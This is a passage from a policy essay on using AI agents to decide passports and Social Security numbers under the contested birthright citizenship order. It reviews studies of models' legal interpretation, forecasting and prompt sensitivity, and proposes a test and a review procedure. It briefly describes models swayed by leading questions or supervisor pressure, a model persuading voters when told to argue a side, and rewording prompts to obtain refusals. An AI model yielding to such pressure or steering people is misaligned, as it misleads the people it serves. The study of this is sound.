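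A model can choose an interpretive method without anyone noticing, as a smaller example from the same project shows. The Third Amendment forbids the government to quarter soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) asked both models whether the Amendment would stop a state governor from moving into someone's house. ChatGPT said it would not, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude said it would, because the Amendment protects homes from government intrusion.

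Without instructions on how to interpret the text, ChatGPT read it literally and Claude read it according to its purpose. A user who consulted only one of them would have seen a confident answer without learning that it depended on a choice of interpretive method. Coan and Surden conclude that AI shifts where judgments are made but doesn't eliminate them, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment". An agency that switched AI suppliers could change its interpretive method even if its instructions stayed the same.

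### Stability across wordings and roles

Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "jurisdiction" in *Barbara*, and some federal judges have begun to ask AI models about ordinary meaning. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models answer such questions dependably, using 138 scenarios about insurance contracts. In one example from the paper, a contractor has insurance for claims arising from his "landscaping" work, and a family sues him over injuries on an in-ground trampoline he installed. The model must decide whether ordinary English speakers would say the policy covers him.

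Purushothama and colleagues put each scenario to 14 open-weight models and GPT-4, asking the question in nine ways. Some versions changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the contractor was *not* covered, and others swapped options A and B. None of these changes affects whether the contractor is covered, but the models' conclusions changed substantially with the format. Their answers were also at best moderately correlated with those of 1,338 American English speakers given the same scenarios.

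In an earlier study that Purushothama and colleagues discuss, Choi reworded five scenarios 2,000 times each and found similar instability. A department that wanted refusals could exploit this sensitivity by trying several phrasings of its instructions and keeping the one that produced them.

These results may not carry over to a capable agent. Purushothama and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to "yes" or "no" as the first word of its answer, so the model could not reason through the problem first. An agent that wrote out its analysis before deciding might answer more consistently. A controlling Supreme Court precedent should also narrow the room for disagreement, and insurance contracts rarely have one.

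A larger study, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), found more stable answers. It compared 43 models with Supreme Court justices, members of Congress and voters. Its Supreme Court data covers 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026, but only 1,444 have recorded votes for individual justices. The researchers told each model to rule as a Supreme Court judge and set the randomness of its answers to the minimum. When they repeated a prompt, the models nearly always gave the same answer. Changing the order of the options also made little difference, except to the smallest model.

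Getting the same answer to the same prompt is only a weak test of consistency, though. Aldahoul and colleagues stress that a model's positions depend heavily on its role and instructions. They argue that a model does not have one underlying ideology in the way a legislator might, and that researchers can measure only the positions it expresses in a particular role. Their broad conclusions held when they removed the role or reworded the prompts, which is reassuring about the average results but less so about any single case.

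They also found that models that look moderate overall often combine strongly liberal positions on some topics with strongly conservative positions on others. So even if a model scores as politically balanced, an agency would have to test it on citizenship to learn much about how it would read the Citizenship Clause.

The same researchers ran an experiment in which voters discussed a policy issue with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, voters' attitudes shifted by more than 10 percentage points compared with conversations without that instruction. Without it, the model had no detectable persuasive effect. A passport supervisor reviewing a legal memo is in a different position from these voters, but the result is still a reason to worry about human review if the department has told the agent which conclusion to defend.

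### The case for using models anyway

Defenders of AI interpretation can reply that critics compare models with an ideal judge who doesn't exist. The nine justices in *Barbara* read the same briefs and disagreed about what the Clause meant. Purushothama and colleagues attribute a version of this reply to the legal scholars David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, who argue that a model can be useful without being perfectly accurate if it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. Judges can also choose whichever dictionary suits them.

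Some evidence suggests that models have advantages over human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded to precedent but not to sympathy, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Posner and Saran don't think this makes the model a better judge, because they think good judging sometimes includes departing from strict rules. But ignoring sympathy is useful in a passport agent, which shouldn't give a family a different answer because its story is more moving.

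Judge Kevin Newsom has consulted AI models in published opinions. In a case about the meaning of "landscaping", he reasoned that judges can learn from models how ordinary people use words, because the models are trained on a wide range of writing, from novels to gossip magazines. In a later case, he proposed a more modest role for models, as a supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

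Newsom's argument is weaker for the Citizenship Clause than for an insurance policy. An originalist needs to know how people used words in the 1860s, but most of a model's training text is far more recent. That text may include more about the birthright order than about the congressional debates of 1866. Purushothama and colleagues add that a model is likely to be summarizing what people have written about a word's meaning rather than observing how they use it. If so, its reading of the Clause could be a summary of the modern controversy.

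Models can make sophisticated legal arguments. In 2025 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from a case he had argued before the Supreme Court and had it answer the justices' actual questions. According to Lawfare's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026), he concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate, though Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. But a passport agent has to decide which side has the better case rather than make the best case for a client.

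When Unikowsky appeared before the Court in March 2026, Justice Alito asked him whether the justices should have Claude decide the case. The question drew laughter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), and he answered no.

The comparison with human judges is fair, and it weakens the argument that AI interpretation should be rejected because models sometimes disagree. It does less to answer the worry about reversals. A judge who agreed with each side as soon as its lawyer finished arguing would not keep her job for long, and other judges' biases would not excuse her.

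### Forecasts of *CASA* and *Barbara*

The evidence from the birthright litigation mostly concerns how well AI predicts rulings. Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, had AI draft an opinion in *Trump v. CASA* before the ruling. The draft correctly anticipated that the six conservative justices would limit universal injunctions, according to AlterNet's *'I told you so'*. But the justices did not decide in *CASA* whether the order was lawful, so the correct forecast doesn't show how the system would have read the Citizenship Clause.

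Chandler later had Google's Gemini draft an opinion in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a case about race and electoral maps. Gemini again predicted that the six conservatives would prevail over the three liberals, and they did. These forecasts were good, but someone who knew only which presidents had appointed the justices would have made the same ones.

*Barbara* was a harder test because the justices did not divide that way. The Economist's forecasting system, SCOTUSbot, creates a "digital twin" of each justice from the justice's votes, speeches and writings. The day after oral argument, The Economist's *Our prediction for how SCOTUS will rule on birthright citizenship* (2026) reported that the system, working from the briefs, had predicted that the administration would lose by 5 to 4 or 6 to 3. The order lost 6 to 3, as predicted, and only five justices relied on the Constitution.

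Eight weeks later the system had changed its prediction to 8 to 1, according to The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026). By then the justices had heard argument and seemed skeptical of the government. The new prediction still had the right winner but missed two of the three dissents.

People made similar mistakes. Chemerinsky predicted in *Trump Is Likely to Lose on Birthright* that the ruling would be 7 to 2, with only Thomas and Alito dissenting, and the University of Washington reported that most observers had expected the same margin. Feldman (2026), who studies the Court statistically, uses *Barbara* as an example of a case in which the argument made the likely winner clearer than the exact coalition.

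These forecasts predicted how the Court would rule without assessing who was right. SCOTUSbot's task was to model the justices, so it could have predicted the ruling perfectly even if the majority had misread the Fourteenth Amendment.

### What Grok said about the case

The chatbot Grok probably doesn't deserve its reputation for getting *Barbara* wrong. On the day of the ruling, the emeritus law professor L. Ali Khan published a conversation with it. In *‘How Would a Newborn Declare Allegiance?’*, he wrote that Grok had predicted a year earlier that Thomas and Alito would uphold birthright citizenship, but both dissented.

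The earlier conversation, published in *‘Do you like mass deportations, Grok?’* (Khan, 2025), does not contain that prediction. Khan had asked about President Trump's threats against Elon Musk, a naturalized citizen, and Rosie O'Donnell, who was born in New York. Grok predicted that Thomas would probably oppose revoking Musk's citizenship without clear evidence of fraud. It predicted that Alito might be more open to revocation if the government proved fraud, but would otherwise probably uphold Musk's protection under the Fourteenth Amendment. Whether the government can take citizenship away from an adult is a different question from whether a visitor's child acquires it at birth, and a justice could consistently answer no to both.

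In the 2026 conversation, Grok called the majority correct on the merits, citing text, history and precedent. But Khan had already told it who won, so this is very weak evidence of what Grok would have concluded beforehand.

The conversation is more useful as an example of how a model responds to leading questions. Khan suggested that Alito would require a newborn to declare allegiance, and Grok correctly replied that he had not written that. Khan later asked whether Alito's approach would require the government to assess the parents' loyalty, and Grok answered that it might. That seems wrong, because Alito's test depends mainly on whether another country automatically claims the child, whatever the parents feel about the United States. Grok also attributed Alito's separate dissent to immigration policy and congressional authority, omitting his central argument from the Civil Rights Act of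 1866. An AI passport agent that summarized the law this loosely could apply a theory that no justice holds.

### How accurate the forecasts are

A single case can't show how well models predict the Court. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on fifteen years of Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments, then tested it on the term that ended with *CASA*. It correctly predicted 74% of individual votes and 82% of case outcomes. The leading aggregator of human predictions did better on votes that term, at 80%, but worse on outcomes, at 76%. Stiglitz warns that one term contains few cases. About sixty cases were argued, so the gap in outcomes is three or four cases.

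Stiglitz's model did best on cases decided in June, getting 90% of them right. Many of those cases are controversial, but he thinks they are predictable because the justices divide along familiar lines. Oral argument improved the forecasts considerably overall but hardly helped predict the votes of Alito, Thomas and Barrett. A forecaster who relied heavily on the skeptical questions in *Barbara* could therefore have misjudged at least two of the dissenters.

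General-purpose models have also improved. Josh Blackman, who helped build an earlier prediction algorithm that was about 70% accurate, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy that anyone can now get far better forecasts by asking an AI agent, though he gave no figures. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) assessed the models more carefully, testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the term that included *Barbara*. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but much of the models' success with individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow grounds. All four models date from 2025, so later ones may do better.

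### Prediction as a method for the passport agent

An agent told to act on the Supreme Court's most likely ruling would probably have issued the Texas girl's passport without having to choose among theories of the Fourteenth Amendment. SCOTUSbot's forecasts differed by as many as three votes, but the order lost in all of them, and the agent needs to know only which side would win.

An agent that relied on vote forecasts would count the wrong things as evidence. Stiglitz's model can learn, for example, that Justice Thomas tends to vote to reverse when Justice Sotomayor criticizes the side defending the lower court's ruling. That pattern may help forecast a vote, but no official could cite it as a reason why a child is or isn't a citizen. A forecast can also change when a justice retires, even though the retirement doesn't change the Constitution the girl was born under.

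O'Keefe and colleagues would keep bribery, concealment and expected pardons out of such predictions. They could also exclude the justices' politics, but ideological alignment accounts for much of the models' accuracy, so a forecaster restricted to legal arguments would probably do noticeably worse. An agency might have to choose between accurate forecasts and forecasts it could explain to an applicant.

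Another difficulty is that the forecasts that look impressive in hindsight drew on much better information than an agent would have had on the day it opened the girl's file. When she was born in April 2025, nobody had filed a brief on citizenship in *Barbara*, and the justices would not hear argument for another year.

An error would also affect every visitor's child at once. Stiglitz reports that his model is well calibrated, meaning that outcomes it gives a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. An agency could plan around that over hundreds of separate cases. But the same question decided the status of the Texas girl and every other visitor's child. If the agent refused passports because it put the government's chances at 75%, and the government then lost, the agent would have been wrong in all of those cases, not a quarter of them.

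Stiglitz raises a broader concern that relying on predictions could stop the law from developing, because people settle or never bring cases that seem likely to lose. Similarly, if an agency's AI agent always issued documents to children who were likely to win in court, few of those disputes would reach a judge. That would be fine for the children, but the agent would have to base its forecasts on older and older decisions.

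Predicting how the Supreme Court will rule is therefore more useful for flagging cases than for deciding them. If an agent concludes from precedent that a child is a citizen but forecasts that the Court will disagree, a lawyer should review the file, but the forecast shouldn't override a precedent that still stands.

### A test on the birthright order

Researchers could use the order to test whether a model applies an interpretive method reliably. The main obstacle is that *Barbara* has been decided. A model trained on the opinion can issue the Texas girl's passport by recalling the outcome instead of applying the method, and telling it to assume that the year is 2025 doesn't prevent this.

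A valid test needs models whose training data ends before June 30, 2026, and that have no internet access during the test. Saved copies of open-weight models are convenient because a developer can't update or withdraw them. Afterward, the researchers should ask each model in a separate conversation how *Barbara* came out, and exclude the results of any model that gives the correct vote. A test of legal AI platforms published in the National Law Review avoided contamination more simply, because its author ran it before the Supreme Court ruled in the case.

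Ideally, some of the models would have training data that ends before January 20, 2025. Training on the scholarship prompted by the order might lead a model to treat the law as much less settled. Older models are weaker, so a difference between the two groups would not prove that the scholarship caused it. The researchers could reduce this problem by testing every model twice with the same file of precedents, statutes and historical sources, once with only material from before the order and once with later briefs and articles added.

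The models should then decide the same applications under varied conditions. They should assume that the order is in effect and that no injunction protects the child.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Applicant | The Texas girl; the boy in Ohio whose parents settled unlawfully; a child of permanent residents; an ambassador's child |
| Method | None named; text and precedent; domicile theory; sole-allegiance theory; the President's reading; court orders alone; prediction |
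| Supervisor's message | No preference; hopes to issue the passport; hopes to refuse it |
| Challenge to the first answer | None; "Are you sure?"; the best argument for the other side; an argument that precedent has already rejected |

This gives 336 combinations. With five wordings of each and five runs of each wording, a model would make 8,400 decisions, which is feasible because the applications are short and the process is automatic. Coan and Surden recommended hundreds or thousands of runs, along with both sides' briefs and different randomness settings. Twenty-five runs per combination are enough to distinguish an agent that issues a passport nine times in ten from one that issues it about half the time, but the researchers would need to pool results across combinations to detect small differences.

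The challenges help distinguish persuasion from sycophancy. An agent following precedent might reasonably reconsider after reading the best case for limiting *Wong Kim Ark* to settled immigrants, but being asked whether it is sure gives it no reason to change its answer. If that question causes as many reversals as the argument does, the agent is responding to pressure.

To measure the supervisor's influence for a given applicant and method, the researchers would take the share of passports issued when the supervisor hopes for a passport and subtract the share issued when the supervisor hopes for a refusal. If the agent issues 90% in the first condition and 30% in the second, the supervisor's hopes changed the rate by 60 percentage points. The difference should be close to zero even for an agent told to follow the President's reading, because a supervisor's private preference is not the President's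 reading.

Before testing begins, lawyers from both sides should write down what each method requires for each applicant. Where they can't agree, as they probably couldn't about the boy in Ohio under the domicile theory, the right response is for the agent to identify the gap and refer the file. Princeton CITP's *Facts & Fictions* (2026) used 20 metrics to judge whether AI-simulated justices asked questions that were realistic and useful for practice. A passport agent also needs separate scores for consistency, resistance to pressure, applying the named method and agreeing with the Supreme Court.

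Agreement with the Court is the least informative of these measures. Suppose one agent issues the Texas girl's passport in every run, even when the researchers told it to apply the domicile theory. It always agrees with *Barbara*, but it ignores its instructions. Another agent refuses her a passport when told to apply the domicile theory and issues one when told to apply *Wong Kim Ark*, whatever the supervisor wants. It disagrees with the Court in many runs, but an agency could rely on it to apply the method it was given.

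The other applicants make it harder for an agent to pass by guessing which political side a method belongs to. The order exempts the children of permanent residents, but under the sole-allegiance theory many of them are not citizens unless Alito's exception applies. An agent that treats every revisionist theory as support for the President would issue a passport to such a child without noticing the problem. An agent that favors applicants would fail on the ambassador's child, who is not a citizen under any of the readings.

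The newest models' training data includes *Barbara*, so researchers would need to test them on a question that the case leaves open. The August 2026 order raises one about the citizenship of children whose parents work for a foreign government but are not diplomats. The Supreme Court has not ruled on an embassy clerk's child, for example, so researchers could not score a model's answer against a decision. They could still measure whether the model applies the method it is given and keeps its answer when a supervisor would prefer another.

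## What an agency using AI to issue documents should do

Even if a model passed every part of such a test, its department would still have to decide what to do with the Texas girl's file. If the order and the precedents conflict, the agent can refuse the passport, issue it or wait for a person to decide. The best choice depends partly on how agencies produce these documents, because a few weeks' delay might be a nuisance for someone waiting for a passport but a serious problem for a newborn who needs Medicaid.

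### How agencies issue the documents

The State Department issued a record 27.3 million passports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Passport Services* (2026). A child's application begins in person at one of more than 7,500 post offices, libraries and other acceptance facilities. It then goes to a passport agency or center, where staff decide whether the child is a citizen. The department aims to finish routine applications in four to six weeks.

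The application form asks whether each parent is a US citizen but not what visa a parent holds. For a child born in the United States, a birth certificate is normally enough to prove citizenship. Hamburger (2025) explains that the country has no central register of births and that its agencies designed their procedures assuming that anyone born there is a citizen. An agent with only the usual documents would therefore not have known that the Texas mother had a student visa.

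The State Department's 2025 plan would have required proof of status with every newborn's application, and Cole, Fritze and Alvarez reported for CNN that even citizen parents might have had to supply it. The department's plan for the August 2026 order is less demanding. It requires parents to make a sworn statement, under penalty of perjury, only if neither of them is a citizen.

Social Security numbers are issued with less scrutiny. Under Enumeration at Birth, parents check a box when they register the birth at the hospital, and the card arrives about four weeks later, according to The American Prospect (2025). The birth data goes to the Social Security Administration electronically (Washington State Hospital Association, *Social Security Administration announces updates to Enumeration at Birth program*), so parents don't file a separate application. The record identifies the parents but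 does not give their immigration status.

The American Prospect predicted after *CASA* that the order would effectively end this program and send millions more people to field offices. The agency later published a milder plan. Cole and colleagues reported that it would first have checked the parents' status automatically. That would presumably have spared most families a visit, though not families like the Texas girl's.

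USCIS issues certificates of citizenship, mostly to people born abroad who are citizens through their parents. Applicants already have to document a parent's citizenship. A child born in Texas would not ordinarily qualify for a certificate, so could not use one in place of a passport.

The 2025 federal inventory listed about 3,600 uses of AI outside the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop. The State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, has roughly 58,000 users, and a department official described AI agents to FedScoop as an "executive assistant" for staff. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* traces the agency's use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence", back more than 20 years and links to a public list of its applications.

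The closest thing to an AI passport agent is a "rules-based adjudication module" that the State Department has been working to pilot. It would speed up low-risk applications under human oversight. Congress has told the department to look for more tools to decide renewals while keeping human authorizing officers. An infant's first passport isn't a renewal, so the instruction to keep human officers may not guarantee the Texas girl a human decision.

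Even a simple module needs a definition of "low-risk". If the department treated having two noncitizen parents as a risk, the module would flag the children of green card holders, whom the 2025 order expressly exempted.

### What a refusal changes

A document recognizes citizenship but does not create it. The State Department defines a passport as a travel document that "verifies" the bearer's identity and nationality, and the order referred to documents "recognizing" citizenship. Likewise, under 8 U.S.C. § 1504, the Secretary of State can cancel a passport that someone obtained erroneously, but the cancellation affects only the document, not the person's citizenship. The Texas girl did not need a passport to be a citizen, and if the order's defenders had been right, a passport would not have made her one.

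Refusing to issue a document can still do a great deal of damage, because other agencies rely on it. Under guidance from HHS, the federal health department, a child born after the order took effect could have proved eligibility for benefits with either a passport or Social Security number issued under the new rules, or a birth certificate and evidence about a parent (Children's Defense Fund, 2025). USDA (2025), the agriculture department, planned similar checks for food assistance.

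One agent's mistake could therefore have spread. If the State Department wrongly refused the girl a passport and Social Security wrongly refused her a number, the benefits office would have had no independent judgment to rely on, and would have asked about her parents and reached the same result. Without a Social Security number, she also could not have opened a Trump Account, a new retirement account for children. The Social Security Administration calls these numbers the "backbone" of the program.

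### Four designs for the same application

If the 2025 order took effect and no injunction protected the Texas girl, her department could build its agent in any of four ways.

| Design | Who decides | What she loses meanwhile | What the agency can undo | How it fails at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the order | The President, through the agent's instructions | Her passport, and perhaps benefits | It can issue later but can't give back missed care or travel | It refuses every covered child, perhaps before any official has read a file |
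| Issue under the prevailing reading | Whoever approves that instruction | Nothing | It can cancel the passport | If the reading is wrong, every document needs cancelling |
| Hold for a human | The reviewer | Her passport, for as long as the hold lasts | It can end the hold but can't return the time | Files pile up, all raising the same question |
| Issue with a flag for later review | Whoever approves the flag, then a later reviewer | Nothing at first | It can find and cancel the passport easily | It builds a list of children whose citizenship the government doubts |

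The Migration Policy Institute projects 222,000 affected births a year, or about 600 a day, which is roughly one in sixteen U.S. births. Not every family wants a passport for a baby, but most want a Social Security number, so the consequences in the fourth column would affect more families applying for Social Security numbers than for passports.

An agent that applies the order is the simplest to build once the department has the parents' papers, and it gives the family a clear refusal to challenge. USCIS planned to soften the order's effect on children like the Texas girl by letting them register for a parent's immigration status, and it proposed to defer enforcement against them until the rules were ready. This would not have helped the boy in Ohio, because his parents had no lawful status for him to share.

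The child loses nothing if the agency issues documents under the prevailing reading of the law, but somebody has to approve them against the President's instruction. The arguments about obeying or refusing therefore apply to that person as much as to the agent. Issuing a document is easier to reverse than refusing one, since a child's passport lasts five years and an infant can't do much with one that she should not have.

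A flag makes a later correction easier. The Social Security Administration (2025) already uses similar flags in its file of number holders to stop card applications that an earlier check linked to suspect evidence. But those flags concern possible fraud, and the Texas girl's parents told the truth. If border officers or benefits staff could see her flag, they might treat her as a suspected noncitizen despite her valid passport. A fair flag would be visible only to the passport office, expire on a set date and allow review only after a controlling court decision. Families might reasonably doubt that a later administration would respect those limits.

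### Whether a hold is really a denial

Holding the file out of caution leaves the girl without a passport, and a hold without a deadline could last as long as the order. A hold is also worse than a refusal in one respect. Under 8 U.S.C. § 1503, if an agency refuses a person in the United States a right on the ground that she isn't a national, she can ask a federal court to declare that she is. A family still waiting for an answer has no final denial to challenge and would probably have to sue over the delay instead.

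USCIS has put whole categories of applications on hold before. One policy covered people from countries it considered high-risk, with some exceptions, according to EB-5 Insights' *USCIS High-Risk Country Policy Explained* (2026). In June 2026, USCIS announced in *Court Order on Hold Policies* (2026) that a court had vacated that policy and two others, and that they no longer applied anywhere in the agency. The comparison is imperfect because those applicants were asking for immigration benefits, but a child with a strong claim to citizenship seems to have a better objection to an open-ended wait than they did.

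The human reviewer may also have no power to help, because the order in the Federal Register covered the department's officers and employees. If the officer who receives the girl's file follows the order, she will still be refused, several weeks later than she would have been without the hold.

More reviewers would not fix this, because they would all be answering the same legal question. A large department could afford them, since 222,000 files at 15 minutes each would occupy about thirty people full time, but it makes more sense for one senior official to answer the question for the whole group.

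Finding the affected children is the larger task. In March 2025, Social Security paused a program that automatically gave numbers to immigrants with new work permits and to newly naturalized citizens (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Social Security Administration pauses granting Social Security numbers to noncitizens*, 2025). According to an estimate in Experian's *Regulatory Update*, the pause would send 60,000 to 75,000 more people to field offices each week. At 3.5 million births a year, switching off the hospital program for all newborns would affect about 67,000 families a week, including families the order did not cover.

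### The cost of each mistake

A simple calculation helps to compare refusing with issuing. Let p be the probability that the girl is a citizen, D the cost of wrongly denying her a passport and I the cost of wrongly issuing one. Denial is a mistake only if she is a citizen, so its expected cost is pD. Issuing is a mistake only if she isn't, so its expected cost is (1 − p)I. Issuing is better when:

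(1 − p)I < pD, or equivalently p > I/(I + D)

If wrongly denying a passport is five times as bad as wrongly issuing one, the agency should issue her the passport unless it thinks the chance that she is a citizen is below 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%.

The factor of five is only an illustration. A baby wrongly denied documents could lose medical coverage or be unable to visit family abroad. A defender of the order would say that wrongful issue mostly harms the public, because it rewards people for coming to give birth, and Justice Alito complained in *Barbara* of a "powerful incentive" to enter or remain illegally. If the defender thinks wrongful issue is five times as bad as wrongful denial, the threshold for issuing rises to five sixths, and an official who put the girl's chances at 90% should still issue. Refusal at 90% would be justified only if wrongful issue were more than nine times as bad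 as wrongful denial.

The same approach works for a hold. Let H be the harm that the delay does to a child who turns out to be a citizen, and assume, in the hold's favor, that the reviewer always gets the right answer at no expense. The expected harm of holding is pH, so issuing at once is better when p exceeds I/(I + H). If the delay does a fifth as much harm as a denial, and a denial is five times as bad as a wrongful issue, then H equals I and the threshold is one half. On those figures, the agency should hold the file only if the girl is probably not a citizen. If the reviewer has to apply the order anyway, there is no reason to hold the file.

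The formula doesn't account for who has the authority to set the threshold. If staff applied a threshold of one sixth to ordinary passport applications, they would issue passports to people who were probably not citizens. Federal regulations put the burden of proving citizenship on the applicant, and a clerk can't use the formula to lower that burden. The formula can help someone who already has the power to set an interim policy.

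The formula also ignores precedent. If there were a one-in-five chance that the justices would abolish the exception for diplomats, that would be above the threshold for giving an ambassador's child a passport. The agency should still refuse, because precedent recognizes the exception. The formula is therefore useful mainly when the controlling decisions leave real doubt.

Finally, the errors are correlated because the same legal question decides every case. An agency that issued documents to all 222,000 children born in a year would make either no mistakes or 222,000.

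Correlation alone moves the threshold only if the harm from each mistake depends on how many there are, which it probably does. Canceling a few passports is routine, but canceling hundreds of thousands would mean sending every family a notice and offering them a hearing. Each wrongful denial also does more harm when there are many, because clinics and schools would face a whole population of young citizens without papers. Both D and I go up, so it isn't clear which way the threshold moves. An agency would at least want a senior person to accept the risk knowingly.

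### A proposed procedure for the next contested order

The procedure below is a proposal that no agency is known to use. It combines a short hold on the legal question with a deadline, so a child does not wait indefinitely for officials to agree.

1. Check whether a court order binds the agency and covers this child. If so, follow it and go to step 7.
2. Find the statute and record the answer it gives on the facts of the file.
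3. Find the controlling precedent and any later decision that narrows or overrules it.
4. Find the official guidance, including any presidential order, and confirm that it is in effect today.
5. If the answers agree, decide the application. If they conflict or are unclear, write a one-page record of the facts, each answer and its source.
6. Send the record to a named official who can decide for every child in the same position. The official decides in writing within the normal processing time. If the official misses the deadline, the agent issues the document under the statute and precedent, with a flag if those are unclear.
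7. Log the decision in a form that a court can inspect.

Executive Order 14215 lets an employee advance a different legal position with the Attorney General's written authorization. The agent can't ask for that authorization, so the official in step 6 should be senior enough to do so. For passports, the obvious choice is the Secretary of State or a close deputy. The State Department's *Passports* (2026), a proposed rule on online renewals, notes that by statute the Secretary issues passports "under such rules as the President shall designate", and that a 1966 executive order delegated the President's authority to the Secretary. A defender of the 2025 order could cite that statute, but a power to make rules about passports does not obviously include a power to decide who is a citizen.

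If the official orders a refusal, the agent does not issue the passport. The official signs the denial, gives the legal reason and tells the family how to challenge it. The child goes without a passport, but her parents have a final decision to take to court, and a judge can see who made it.

The log should hold the agent's exact instructions, the legal sources it retrieved, the facts it used and the model version. A summary of the instructions would not be enough, because small changes in wording have altered models' legal conclusions in tests. The version matters because agencies change suppliers. The State Department has already replaced Claude as the model behind StateChat, according to Nextgov's *State Department* page.

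Government lawyers would probably object that such a log exposes confidential legal advice. The agency can keep its lawyers' memos separate and still record which rule the agent applied and who approved it. Parents without lawful status worry that immigration officers will read the file. The log should therefore record the child's legal category but leave out her parents' address and other details the decision did not require.

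### January 2025

When Trump signed the order on January 20, no injunction existed, but the order covered only births from February 20, so no affected child was waiting for documents yet. The department could have run steps 2 to 5 on a hypothetical file. The agent would have recorded that the statute and *Wong Kim Ark*, as officials had long read them, made a visitor's child a citizen, and that the order excluded her. The official would have had a month to answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *CASA v. Trump* (2026) dates that court's first injunction to February 5, and by then step 1 would have settled the matter.

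Defenders of the President's reading would object most strongly at this stage. They would ask why official guidance comes fourth when employees must treat it as controlling, and why an official's silence should lead to a passport the President has forbidden. The official can prevent that with one signature, but the default favors the applicant, and the agency would have to defend that default as a judgment about which mistake is worse. A defender of the domicile theory would object earlier, at step 3, that *Wong Kim Ark* does not decide a visitor's case. The record should include that argument so the official knows how a competent lawyer would attack the agent's answer.

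Supporters of law-following AI would object if the official signed the refusal, because the agent would have identified an applicant as a citizen and then let the department turn her away. This is a real drawback of the procedure. But the alternative is an agent that issues passports against a direct instruction from the person legally responsible for them, which would be hard to accept when the agent's legal judgment has had so little testing.

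### July 2025

In early July the agent would have found at step 4 that the postponed ban on documents was not yet in effect, and would have issued the Texas girl's passport. From July 17 it would have reached the same result at step 1 because of the New Hampshire injunction. Checking dates would also have kept the agent from using the State Department implementation plan.

The Social Security Administration was a harder case because the New Hampshire injunction did not name it. On August 7, the Maryland court protected an identical class of children in a lawsuit where the Social Security commissioner was a defendant. Before then, the agency's AI agent would have sent the conflict to the official if it found no other injunction that clearly applied.

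People who think the agent should follow only court orders would accept step 1 but see no need for the rest. Those who want it to predict the Supreme Court's ruling would want that prediction in the record, which seems harmless if it only brings a lawyer in sooner.

### July 2026

After *Barbara*, the precedent at step 3 covers the Texas girl directly. In July the 2025 order was still the President's latest instruction on the subject, even though the justices had held it unconstitutional, so an agent that ranked such instructions above precedent might have kept refusing. Under the procedure, the official closes the conflict in writing, withdraws any contrary guidance and uses the log to find and reopen files the agency had refused. The agency should remove flags on children like the girl the same day.

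The chance that a later Court will overrule *Barbara* doesn't justify keeping the flags, though someone who agrees with Justice Thomas might want to. Any precedent might be overruled, so by that reasoning the agency would never remove them. Defenders of the President's reading have little reason to object to removing them, since the Solicitor General told the justices that the government would respect the Supreme Court's opinions as well as its judgments.

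The August 2026 order would bring the procedure back into use within weeks. In September, the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule under which the child of a foreign government employee is not a citizen at birth unless a parent is a US citizen. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO Continuing to Protect the Meaning and Value of American Citizenship* (2026), the department promised not to apply the rule to children protected by the Maryland injunction. This promise shows that an agency can write a court's order into its own instructions.

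If an embassy clerk's daughter had been born that October to two foreign parents and the Maryland injunction had not covered her, the agent would have recorded the precedents as unclear, because *Barbara* did not specify whether a clerk counts as a representative of a foreign sovereign. If the official had then missed the deadline, the agent would have issued her a passport with a flag.

On November 25, Judge Christopher Cooper certified a class and blocked the new order for its members. The ACLU's *Federal Court Blocks New President Trump Birthright Citizenship Executive Order* (2026) quotes him as writing that the President "cannot carve out new exceptions to birthright citizenship". If the clerk's daughter belongs to that class, the agent now issues her passport at step 1. The flag should stay until a higher court rules, because a preliminary injunction protects her for now but doesn't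 finally decide whether she is a citizen.
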